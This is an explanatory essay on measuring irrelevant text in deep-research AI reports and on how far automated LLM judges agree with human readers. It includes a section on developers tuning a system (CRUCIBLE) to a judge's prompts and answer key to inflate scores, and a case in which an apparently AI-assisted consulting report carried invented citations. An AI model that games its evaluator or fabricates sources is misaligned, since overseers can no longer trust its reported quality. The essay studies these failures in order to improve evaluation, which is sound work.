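These were short chat answers. Even answers to questions that called for analysis averaged 393 words, and a typical answer had about six citations. A preference for longer answers at this length may not hold for research reports of 4,000 to 8,000 words.

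### Short suggestions or long reports

Researchers who read parts of deep-research reports about their own projects often wanted something shorter. *OMAKASE* (Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that reads a researcher's project notes, sends questions to a deep-research system for scientific papers, and turns the resulting reports into short suggestions, such as citing a certain paper or comparing results with a certain method.

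The team recruited 11 researchers, mostly PhD students, and analysed the ratings of ten, because one had submitted documents in the wrong order. For each of 12 questions, participants picked the two report sections they expected to be most useful. They then rated those sections and the assistant's suggestion from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Short suggestion | Section expected to be most useful | Better of the two sections |
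|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the project | 5.87 | 5.22 | No significant difference from suggestion |
| Suggests a concrete action | 6.01 | 4.15 | 4.75 |
| Suits the current stage of work | 5.50 | 4.88 | No significant difference from suggestion |

A reader who went through two sections could therefore find material as relevant as the suggestion, but still had to work out what to do with it. The suggestions' clearest advantage was that they offered concrete actions, as the team had designed them to do. The assistant had also read the project notes, so the result doesn't show that shortening a report is enough to make it useful.

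Nine of the ten found it easy to tell whether a suggestion was worth reading. One of them said the reports needed much more skimming and put the chance that a response was worth reading at "probably 20%". This figure is one person's impression, not a measured share of noise. Two others had no trouble skimming the reports.

Four participants clearly preferred the suggestions. One strongly preferred the reports, which had more detail about the citations and more technical depth. Others wanted a report for an overview or at the start of a project, and suggestions later, when designing experiments or writing. The participant who gave the 20% estimate also complained that some suggestions made a "leap" too early. The report had included the correct caution that nothing quite comparable existed, but the shorter version left it out.

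Many short items can also take a long time to read. In a trial of an earlier version, ten researchers had 15 to 20 minutes to read all the suggestions for their projects, and none finished.

### Deciding which sources to open

People may read a summary and never open the source. Siangliulue and colleagues emailed paper recommendations to 28 researchers over eight weeks in 2025, and the median click rate was 9.0%. Twelve of the 28 had no recorded activity, although interviews suggested that most of the twelve had read the emails. The links were for further reading rather than evidence for a claim, so people might open a report's citations more or less often.

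Labels may help readers choose what to read. *Improving Attributed Long-Form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (Zhao, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 participants read reports by Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions the participants wanted answered. One group saw a label on each paragraph and highlighted citation giving its purpose, such as "background" or "compare and contrast", with a short explanation. The other group relied on section titles, first sentences and extracts from the sources.

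Participants rated 349 paragraphs and 416 citations across 71 reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw labels gave an average of 4.47 for how well the display helped them decide whether to read a paragraph, compared with 3.84 for those who didn't. Their confidence about what they would learn from a cited paper averaged 4.46 with labels and 3.62 without. Some participants without labels found the extracts long and hard to relate to the report.

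With only 20 people split between two groups, a few generous raters could account for part of the gap. The ratings also measure confidence, not whether the cited paper contained what the reader expected. The model that wrote the report also wrote the labels, so if it misunderstood a paper, the label would probably repeat the mistake and could discourage readers from opening the paper to check.

### Richer reports and worse forecasts

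Financial forecasts allow a stricter test of usefulness than readers' ratings, because they can be checked against the earnings companies later report. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied what happened after the financial data service FactSet launched an AI platform called Mercury in December 2023. Analysts can ask Mercury questions in ordinary language, and it searches FactSet's databases and draws charts. It isn't a deep-research tool, but it does a similar job of finding and presenting material.

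The team examined 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. This removes trends that affected both groups equally.

After the launch, the FactSet reports gained 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis relative to the others. Analysts were also more likely to publish them within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate on this measure:

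(median error of all analysts covering the company − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of the errors

If the median error is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 4 cents, an analyst who is wrong by 8 cents scores 0.5. The FactSet reports' average score fell by 0.157 relative to the others, which in this example would mean an extra error of about 0.6 cents. The reports also prompted less trading, by 21% of the average response to a report.

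Xue and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to analysts' limited capacity to process information. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads lost little or no accuracy. The FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals about future earnings, and reports with more of these conflicts tended to have worse forecasts.

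To test whether the information itself had got worse, the team trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to forecast earnings from the reports' signals, company accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The program did slightly better than the analysts overall, and its accuracy didn't fall for FactSet reports after the launch. The team also found no increase in repetition and no sign that the fastest reports suffered most, which would have suggested that analysts were skipping their review to save time.

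This is good evidence that the reports still contained useful information. It's weaker evidence about attention, because the program received numbers that another language model had extracted, while the analysts had to find and interpret the material themselves.

A bigger weakness is that the team could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts used Mercury. FactSet's preview programme for AI products had reached just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year, so some of the "AI" reports probably involved no AI from FactSet. Analysts also chose whether to cite FactSet, and the share of reports citing it rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Reports citing rival data services showed no similar changes, so an industry-wide trend is a less likely explanation.

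Xue and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Bertomeu and colleagues, which used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to study analysts and found that access to AI helped accuracy. Both results may be right. Xue and colleagues argue that ChatGPT mainly took over routine work, which left analysts more time to think, whereas Mercury gave them more to consider. A deep-research tool can have either effect. It may save the transport officer a week of searching, or leave the officer with 80 sources on electric buses to read the evening before the council votes.

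### The price of a check

The time a user saves depends on what happens after the report arrives:

time saved = manual research time − reading time − checking time − expected loss from missed errors

The last term has to be in the same unit as the others, such as the minutes it would take to put a mistake right. For claims that nobody checks, it is:

expected loss = unchecked claims × share that are wrong × minutes lost per error

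Suppose the officer's report contains 87 claims and 5% of them are wrong. Gemini's reports in DeepResearchEval averaged 87 claims, with an error rate close to 5%. Suppose also that doing the research by hand would take ten hours, since most readers in Lee's test estimated at least that long for their reports. Xue and colleagues measured publication dates rather than hours of work, so their study doesn't provide a better figure.

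Reading the report takes 30 minutes, and checking each claim takes two. The decision to buy the buses depends on 15 of the claims, and an error in one of those would cause 40 hours of extra work. An error in any of the other 72 would add ten minutes. For now, we assume that a check always catches an error.

| What the officer checks | Checking time | Expected loss | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
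| Nothing | 0 minutes | 1,836 minutes | −1,266 minutes |
| The 15 claims behind the decision | 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 504 minutes |
| All 87 claims | 174 minutes | 0 minutes | 396 minutes |

Checking the 15 important claims saves more than eight hours. Checking the other 72 takes another 144 minutes but avoids an expected loss of only 36 minutes. Checking nothing loses the officer 21 hours on average, but the officer may not notice the risk, because there is a 46% chance that all 15 important claims are right if errors occur independently. Someone who skips the checks without consequence may well skip them again.

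A check is worth making if the chance of an error multiplied by the time the error would waste is greater than the time the check takes. With a 5% error rate and two-minute checks, a claim is worth checking if an error in it would waste more than 40 minutes. If the officer found that three of the 15 important claims were wrong, they might assume a 20% error rate for the rest. The threshold would then drop to ten minutes, and the other 72 claims would be on the borderline.

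Checking a figure in a long council report will probably take more than two minutes. At ten minutes a claim, checking all 87 would take 14 and a half hours, longer than doing the research by hand. Checking only the 15 important ones would take two and a half hours.

Evans's complaint that checking uses up the time saved is right for small jobs. If the manual research would take only two hours, a full check at two minutes a claim would make the job take the officer 84 minutes longer than doing it by hand, though checking only 15 claims would still save 24 minutes. The complaint also holds for a table in which every number matters, because every number then needs checking. For a ten-hour job with a few decisive claims, the selective checks that Wong and colleagues recommend make more sense.

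The time saved by checking 15 claims depends heavily on how many errors the checks catch. If they miss one error in five, perhaps because the officer reads only the cited page and that page is wrong, the saving falls from 504 minutes to 144. For the highest-stakes decisions, a second independent source is more useful than a quick look at another dozen minor claims.

The formula is biased against the tools in that it assumes manual research has no errors. Even medical researchers misquote their sources in about 17% of statements, so a full comparison would count the expected loss from the officer's own mistakes against manual research. The formula also leaves out the time the officer spends looking for what the report omits, which biases it in the tools' favor.

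### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting and accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. It included case studies from around the world, with 45 citations. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and faulty references, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an audit of those citations.

Only five citations correctly identified a real source. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was used, because a person would be unlikely to repeatedly paraphrase titles or to list a report's subject as its author. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The case is therefore evidence about the consequences of poor checking, but not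 about the reliability of ChatGPT's, Gemini's or any other deep-research tool.

GPTZero also compared the case studies with the 33 sources it could identify, but didn't try to verify every claim. It labelled 12 sources as supporting the case study, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. An accurate reference didn't guarantee support, since only one of the five accurate references led to a source that fully supported its case study. The other 11 fully supporting sources had references with faulty details.

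Some of the errors would have been obvious to anyone who opened the source. The report's source for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway company was a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI. The source for a claim about a Dutch telecoms company was referring to human agents. Another case study said an Austrian electricity company used AI agents to manage household energy, but the closest match for its citation was a press release about the company's investment in a Swedish start-up.

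GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such mistakes, but others confirmed some of them. The *Financial Times* verified inaccuracies in the report, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The bank UBS called the description of its AI use "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said the claims about its service were "not accurate". The UK's National Health Service and Transport for London also disputed the report's claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. KPMG withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published.

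Checking 45 citations at two minutes each would take an hour and a half. The vague ones would take longer, but a citation that nobody can trace is already a reason to remove the claim or find another source. The missed errors also affected others besides KPMG. UBS and the others had to correct false statements about themselves, and readers may have relied on examples that didn't exist.

Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report before the audit, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini had cited it too. Withdrawing the report doesn't remove those mentions. If a news article repeats one of the false case studies, a research tool can cite the article, and a reader who opens the link will find that the page supports the claim.

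## Whether automated judges agree with careful readers

Most of the scores in the previous sections came from automated judges. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* lists 12 benchmarks for research systems, all of which use a language model for scoring. The main reason is cost. In that study, experts earned about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same question. Comparing nine tools with each other on 40 questions would take 480 such sessions, or at least 360 hours, and cost more than $11,000 for one opinion on each pair of reports. The experts would have to start again whenever a product changed.

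A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same reports. It is right if a careful reader would reach that verdict too. Consistency is much easier to test because nobody has to read the reports.

### Consistent but wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, mostly on pairs of chatbot answers. They repeated the comparisons and swapped the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. But it favoured one position, which won 69% of the time. Each answer appeared equally often in both positions, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Such a judge as Qwen 3 8B might choose the same one of two reports on electric buses ten times in a row, then choose the other when their order was swapped.

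A high rate of agreement with people can also mislead. Suppose 45 of the 50 sentences in a report are useful and five are noise. A judge that labels every sentence useful agrees with a careful reader 90% of the time but finds no noise at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example both agreement figures are 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

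Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement between automated judges and people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but they put chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties are a likelier explanation, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges agreed with people on only about 65% of all comparisons.

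### Planting a known fault

Readers often disagree about how good a report is, which makes it hard to say when a judge is wrong. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the faults themselves:

1. They took a report, or the record of a research agent's steps, and checked that a certain fault was absent from a chosen place.
2. A language model rewrote that passage or step to include the fault and left the rest unchanged.
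3. Two people checked that only the new version had the fault and that the edit hadn't introduced another major one. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86.
4. A judge scored the two versions separately. It passed only if it gave the original a higher score.

The test has 472 pairs. The best of the 14 judges passed 45.7% of the tests on faulty reasoning, 54.5% on faulty tool use (such as misreading a search result) and 47.5% on finished reports. GPT-5.4 passed 38% of the report tests and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35%.

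A judge fails a test if it gives both versions the same score, so these results don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning tests, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score each time. One altered figure among the 50 sentences of the bus report may not lower a score from 8 to 7. The judges' overall scores were therefore too coarse to reveal one fault in a report, even a serious one.

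Judging reports in pieces, with the same kind of rubric, raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. But judges that saw the whole text were better at detecting when a report went off topic. A judge that looks for noise therefore needs to check each passage closely while taking into account the purpose of the whole report.

Some systems write several drafts and let a judge choose the best, which is harder than comparing two. The judges did worse at picking the original when it was grouped with four to seven faulty versions than when it was paired with one.

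### Long reports and length bias

Most tests of automated judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built LongJudgeBench, which contains texts averaging about 9,250 tokens and verdicts from human experts. They tried eight judges, each with four kinds of instructions. The 32 combinations matched the experts 56% of the time on average, and the best did so 67% of the time.

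The table shows averages over the eight judges, calculated from the team's results. A reference is a model answer or expert text that the judge can use for comparison.

| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports from DeepResearch Bench | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports the team collected | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
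| Whether a final answer is correct | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |

A reference helped the judges most when there was one right answer. Rubrics helped with research reports, but nothing helped the judges recognise medical insight. Some of the low scores reflect missing verdicts, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong. Judges gave no verdict when the text was too long for them or when they refused to assess it.

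A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's direction was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly software commands and general information, with only a few sentences on the uncertain direction. Qwen3-Max, the automated judge, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. This case alone doesn't prove that length raised the score, because the judge might add about three points to every report and still rank them correctly. But most of the report was noise to that user, and the judge's score didn't reflect that.

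*Length bias* is a tendency to prefer longer text regardless of its content. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, so length explained almost none of the variation in their choices.

That result is encouraging for chatbot answers, which averaged only about 200 tokens on MT-Bench. But it comes from a single set of instructions and is weak evidence of how a judge would choose between texts of 2,000 and 8,000 words. A judge with no preference for long texts could also assess them badly. In LongJudgeBench, accuracy generally fell with length in three of the six sets of texts and showed no such trend in the other three. Neither study ran the direct test of padding a research report without adding information.

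### Replacing one score with many small questions

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) first had automated judges rate whole research reports from 0 to 10. Their ratings agreed with people's less than 60% of the time. The team's conference slides report agreement of under 50% on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges' explanations were often vague, along the lines of "the report is overall well written". After an initial favorable assessment, the judges rarely checked the details.

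The team then scored each quality separately, using a method suited to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged every report, and the team averaged their scores.

| Quality | What the judges do | Reported agreement | What people assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answer ten yes-or-no questions | 98.3% | 300 answers |
| Coverage | Answer a checklist written for the question | 100% | 72 answers |
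| Depth | Compare two reports in both orders | 92.5% | 40 comparisons on which judges had disagreed |
| Consistency | List contradictions | 82.0% | 128 contradictions the judges had listed |
| Missing citations | List claims without a proper source | 85.9% | 128 problems the judges had listed |

The slides also give 87.1% for checking whether the cited pages support the claims.

These figures are less impressive than they look. For presentation, an expert first answered each question alone, then read three judges' answers and reasons and chose which of them to prefer. The expert preferred GPT-5's answer in 85% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 95%, and at least one of the two in 98.3%. The 98.3% doesn't show how often the two models' average matched the expert's first answer, and a persuasive explanation may have changed some experts' minds.

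For contradictions, the 82% is the share of the judges' findings that people accepted, so it doesn't account for contradictions the judges missed. If a judge found ten of the 28 noisy sentences in the bus report and the officer accepted all ten, agreement would be 100% even though the judge missed 18.

The figures of under 50% and 82% to 100% therefore measure different things. Smaller questions probably do help, since judges in *Time to REFLECT* also found more faults when they worked piece by piece, but how much they help is unknown. Using two judges can cancel out their individual biases, but not a mistake they both make.

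*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research system, uses an even more lenient check. Five people read a judge's scores and reasons and marked each one reasonable or unreasonable. They accepted 97.5%. But a 6 and an 8 might both seem reasonable for the same report, so this doesn't show that readers would have given the same scores themselves.

### CompareDR and the current products

In CompareDR, the November 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a judge scores each report against a checklist, then compares the reports in pairs. The benchmark has 360 reports from nine systems and 1,099 criteria that people reviewed.

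Using the full method, the judge, GPT-5.5, matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86%, with a kappa of 0.75. It failed to recognise any of the seven ties and chose the opposite winner in four other pairs. When GPT-5.5 simply read both reports and picked one, it matched 67, a difference that could easily be chance. All 80 preferences came from one careful reader on the project team, and another reader might agree with the judge less often.

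The judge did worse on deliberate revisions. Three people reviewed plans to make each of 40 reports better, worse, or different but equally good. An AI model carried out the plans, and people confirmed the results. The revisions mostly kept the facts and topics and changed the analysis, the caveats or the presentation. RACE, the method from DeepResearch Bench, is shown for comparison.

| Revision | CompareDR recognised | RACE recognised |
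|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

CompareDR missed more than half of the revisions that made a report worse, even though the team had used these same revisions to set the cut-off for a tie. This test used a different judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which may explain part of the drop. Revisions are also harder to tell apart than reports from two different products.

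These are the scores of the nine systems, out of 100:

| System | Total | Meets the request | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research (GPT-6) | 83.1 | 93.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| LongCat | 82.6 | 93.6 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 66.6 |
| Kimi Researcher (K3) | 78.9 | 90.9 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Claude Research (Opus 5) | 66.9 | 86.7 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 45.3 |
| MiniMax Agent (M3) | 64.5 | 84.4 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 57.6 |
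| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.0 | 78.9 | 36.4 | 46.8 | 46.3 |
| DuMate | 56.1 | 82.9 | 35.1 | 37.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini deep research (3.7 Flash) | 51.2 | 81.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Qwen deep research (3.8 Max) | 38.5 | 70.2 | 16.1 | 14.2 | 12.4 |

The total also includes the evidence scores. As in other tests, the systems were best at doing what the user had explicitly asked.

The order of the top two systems, ChatGPT and LongCat, is uncertain. Most of the research team work for LongCat's maker, and the judge, GPT-5.5, comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When other models judged a smaller set of 20 questions and four systems, DeepSeek's model ranked the systems in the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro put LongCat ahead of ChatGPT.

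LongCat's score also depends heavily on which of its reports the judge scored. LongCat scored 68.8 in the set of reports from seven systems that Wu and colleagues used to test agreement with people, about 14 points lower than in the main table. Five rivals had the same scores for meeting the request in both sets, which suggests that the team used new reports for LongCat but not for them. A newer version of LongCat may explain the gain, but a ranking is fairer if every system gets the same chance to submit new reports.

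### When a system knows the judge's questions

A judge that agrees with readers on ordinary reports may stop agreeing with them once developers start tailoring reports to the judge. Dietz and colleagues tested this in *Insider Knowledge* with their CRUCIBLE system on 19 report requests from the 2024 TREC test.

CRUCIBLE normally drafts a list of questions, finds sentences that answer them and assembles these sentences into a report. For the experiment, the team replaced these questions with the answer key and gave CRUCIBLE the judge's prompts, so that it could discard any sentence the judge would reject. The resulting reports scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for nugget recall, nugget density, relevant sentences and citation support.

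The team doesn't regard these scores as a real achievement. When its members compared an ordinary CRUCIBLE report with a tuned one about the same weedkiller lawsuits, they couldn't agree which had more relevant facts. But one member trusted the tuned report's citations more, so the filter that inflated the scores may also have brought some real improvement.

Results from TREC in 2025 support this. When one team filtered citations with the judge's prompts, automated citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's various methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a related test where people checked the citations, the methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The automated judge showed almost no difference between methods that people scored very differently, although the two tests used different tasks.

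Commercial developers can get a weaker version of this effect without cheating. The questions and scoring criteria of several benchmarks are public, and a team that keeps adjusting its tool until the score rises may be learning how the judge scores reports. Dietz and colleagues therefore recommend blind testing, in which developers submit a system without seeing the prompts or the answer key.

Hiding the key may not be enough, because a system can guess parts of it. CRUCIBLE came up with one of the key's questions on its own, about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay a particular man. Keys drafted by a language model are probably easier to guess than these human-written ones. People still need to check whether a higher score means a better report.

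### Which tasks judges do well

Careful readers don't always agree with each other either. Experts in the study by Du and colleagues agreed on which of two reports was better 68% of the time, slightly less often than the judge agreed with them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts agreed with each other on 55% of pairs and with the judge on 52%. Those figures treat a pair as a disagreement when only one side calls a tie. With half credit for those pairs, agreement between the experts rises to 83%.

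Agreement also depends on the task:

| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a report contains a point from an answer key | 83% and 91% agreement | *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) and *DRBench* (2025) |
| Check a claim against its source | 69% to 75% agreement | *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* |
| Choose the better of two reports | 52% to 86% agreement | *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*; Du and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
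| Choose the report with less irrelevant text | 43% to 55% agreement | *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* |
| Give a lower score to a report with one planted fault | At most 47.5% passed | *Time to REFLECT* |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because guessing would succeed more often on some tasks than on others. The 91% in *DRBench* corresponds to a kappa of 0.68, which implies that chance would have produced about 73% agreement. Still, judges do best when the question is narrow and the text they are given contains the answer. They also agree with people more on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer grades. Huang and colleagues found that all three judges they tested matched people more closely when "partly covered" counted as "not covered".

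Two reports are harder to compare when they are close in quality, which is why a judge can match 69 of 80 preferences between different products but overlook a small change within one report. Results from short answers also don't carry over to research reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, but in CompareDR it reversed 15% of its verdicts on pairs of research reports when their order changed.

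Judges are also better at ranking systems than at ranking single reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts' was 0.40 for whole systems but only 0.25 for individual reports, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Averaging over many questions cancels out random mistakes but not a consistent bias, such as favoring one system's style.

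Finding noise is one of the tasks on which automated judges and experts agree least. The judge and the experts each marked irrelevant passages, and 43% to 55% of the time they agreed on which of two reports did better, or that the two were equal. Agreement was higher when the experts had written the questions themselves. When experts later reviewed the disputed passages along with the judge's reasons, they insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, they changed their minds or accepted the judge's view as a matter of opinion.

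Much of the disagreement about noise may therefore come from unclear cases rather than plain mistakes. Two transport officers might disagree about whether a paragraph on charging standards is worth keeping. If an automated judge estimates how much of the bus report is noise, people who know what the report is for would need to label a sample of sentences to show how often the judge is wrong and to correct the estimate.

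## How to run a study that measures the share of noise

Three people can measure how much of a deep-research tool's reports is noise. One collects the reports and records which tool wrote each, and the other two label sentences. The plan below uses 30 questions and 600 labelled sentences. A labeller needs about 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word report and perhaps two minutes for each of 20 sentences, so the two labellers spend about 60 hours in total. At $31 an hour, the rate experts earned in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the labelling costs less than $2,000.

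### Collecting the reports

1. Get 30 questions from people who need the answers, such as the transport officer.
2. Ask each person what they will use the report for and what they already know, and write it down. The officer might note that the council votes in March and that they already have the purchase prices.
3. Write the answer key before anyone sees a report, then date it and leave it alone. If a labeller later finds a useful fact that the key lacks, put it on a separate list and calculate recall with and without it.
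4. Run each question three times, each time in a new conversation with the tool's memory switched off, because the same prompt can produce very different reports. Record the product, mode, model and date.
5. Save every cited page the same day, before any of them change or disappear.
6. Convert the reports to plain text in a single format and remove anything that identifies the tool.
7. For each question, pick one of the three reports at random, then pick 20 of its sentences at random.
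8. Have two people read the whole report and label the 20 sentences separately.

The labellers have to read the whole report because they can't recognise a repeated sentence without knowing what came before it. They may recognise a tool by its style even when its name is hidden, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess which tool wrote each report. If they guess better than chance, the labelling wasn't really blind.

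If people label only one of the three reports for each question, they can cover more questions with the same amount of work. An automated judge can label all 90 reports to show how much the noise varies between runs. Repeating a question reduces only the random variation between runs. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a second run cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the team chose.

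Taking 20 sentences from every report gives a short report as much weight as a long one. A team that wants to measure the share of noise across all the text should weight each report by its length.

### A labelling guide

TREC BioGen's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* is a good model. People who assess medical answers use it to label each statement as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate. A statement is unnecessary if, for example, it is trivial ("many treatment options exist"), only recommends seeing a doctor, or describes the causes of a disease when the question is about treatments. A statement is borderline if it is good to know but not required, such as a mention of an experimental treatment when the question is about established ones.

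A guide for research reports needs more labels, because the team wants to know what kind of noise it has found:

| Label | When to use it | Borderline case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the question | It doesn't help this reader with this question | Electric car sales, in the bus report | Off the question, unless the report links them to the buses, for example through shared chargers |
| Repeated | The report has already given this information | The loss of range again, now with the temperature | Not repeated, because the temperature is new |
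| Generic | It would fit almost any report on a similar subject | "Costs depend on local electricity prices" | Generic, unless the sentence gives the town's price |
| Already known | The reader wrote down that they know it | A purchase price that differs from the officer's figure | Not known, because the officer needs to hear about the difference |
| False | Good evidence contradicts it | A figure that was right two years ago | False, if the report presents it as current |
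| Unsupported | It needs a source, but has none or has one that doesn't support it | The cited page is behind a paywall | "Could not check", counted separately |
| Useful | No other label fits | A warning that no town has tested this bus in frost | Useful, because the gap matters to the decision |

If two labels fit a sentence, the labeller uses the one nearer the top of the table and notes the other in a second column. For example, a false sentence that appears three times is labelled "false" once and "repeated" twice, with "false" noted in the second column for both repeats.

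If a sentence makes two claims that need different labels, such as a supported claim about a purchase and an unsupported one about a saving, the labellers split it and count the words in each part. They treat each table row as a sentence and leave out headings.

The "already known" label lets the team calculate the noise share for this reader and for someone new to the subject.

### When the labellers disagree

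The labellers should first try the guide on about 100 sentences from reports outside the study. Suppose they get this result, with noise meaning off the question, repeated or generic:

| | B: noise | B: not noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: noise | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| A: not noise | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 84 sentences. But if each had picked 40 sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 52, because 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

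κ = (0.84 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.67

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a widely used scale on which a kappa of 0.61 or more counts as "substantial agreement". The same rate of agreement gives a much lower kappa when noise is rare, so the team should publish the table as well as the kappa.

Real labellers may do much worse than 0.67. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, three professional copy-editors decided whether whole texts were "slop", and the kappas for the three pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. The editors applied the label to 36% of articles on average, so it wasn't rare enough to explain agreement this close to chance, though the paper partly blames its rarity. They agreed more on where the problems were, since 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. Labels for specific faults didn't solve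 the problem, as kappa for relevance was still only 0.17 after three rounds of discussion.

When agreement is low, the labellers should go through the disputed sentences together and work out why they disagreed. In the slop study's pilot round, most disagreements were about what the labels meant and how to apply them. The fix for such disagreements is to rewrite the guide and test it on new sentences.

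Other disagreements arise because the labellers want different things from the report. An engineer might want two paragraphs on charging standards that a finance officer would delete. The team can give both labellers the same written description of the reader, since more training would only teach one of them to label against their own judgement. If kappa rises, they had been picturing different readers. If it doesn't, the person who asked the question can settle the disputes.

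A team that wants results for both kinds of reader should publish a separate noise share for each. If the engineer finds 30% noise and the finance officer 50%, the average of 40% is wrong for both. The team should also show how much the disputed sentences could change the share. In the table above, both labellers called 32% of the sentences noise and at least one called 48% noise, so the share could be anywhere between those figures.

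### The error margin

Suppose the labellers settle their disputes and find that 240 of the 600 sentences, or 40%, are noise. Another 600 sentences would have given a slightly different figure. If the sentences are independent, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 600) = 3.9 percentage points

But sentences from the same report tend to resemble each other. A padded report has noise throughout, so its twentieth sentence tells the team less than the first sentence of a new report. The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two sentences from one report are no more alike than two from different reports, and 1 if all the sentences in a report get the same label. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's *design effect* shows how much the resemblance increases the variance:

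design effect = 1 + intraclass correlation × (sentences per report − 1)

With a correlation of 0.1 between sentences in the same report and 20 sentences per report, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. This multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 2.9, raising it from 3.9 to 6.7 points. The 600 sentences give only as much precision as about 207 independent ones.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and the team should estimate the real figure from its own labels. The effect can be larger. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled when the calculation accounted for the similarity between questions on the same passage.

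More reports help much more than more sentences from each report:

| Reports | Sentences from each | Total sentences | Margin with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 600 | 8.7 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 6.7 points |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 6.1 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 5.4 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 4.6 points |

Doubling the number of sentences from the same 30 reports would narrow the margin of error by only 0.6 points. Taking 600 sentences from 120 reports would narrow it by two points, but someone would have to read all 120.

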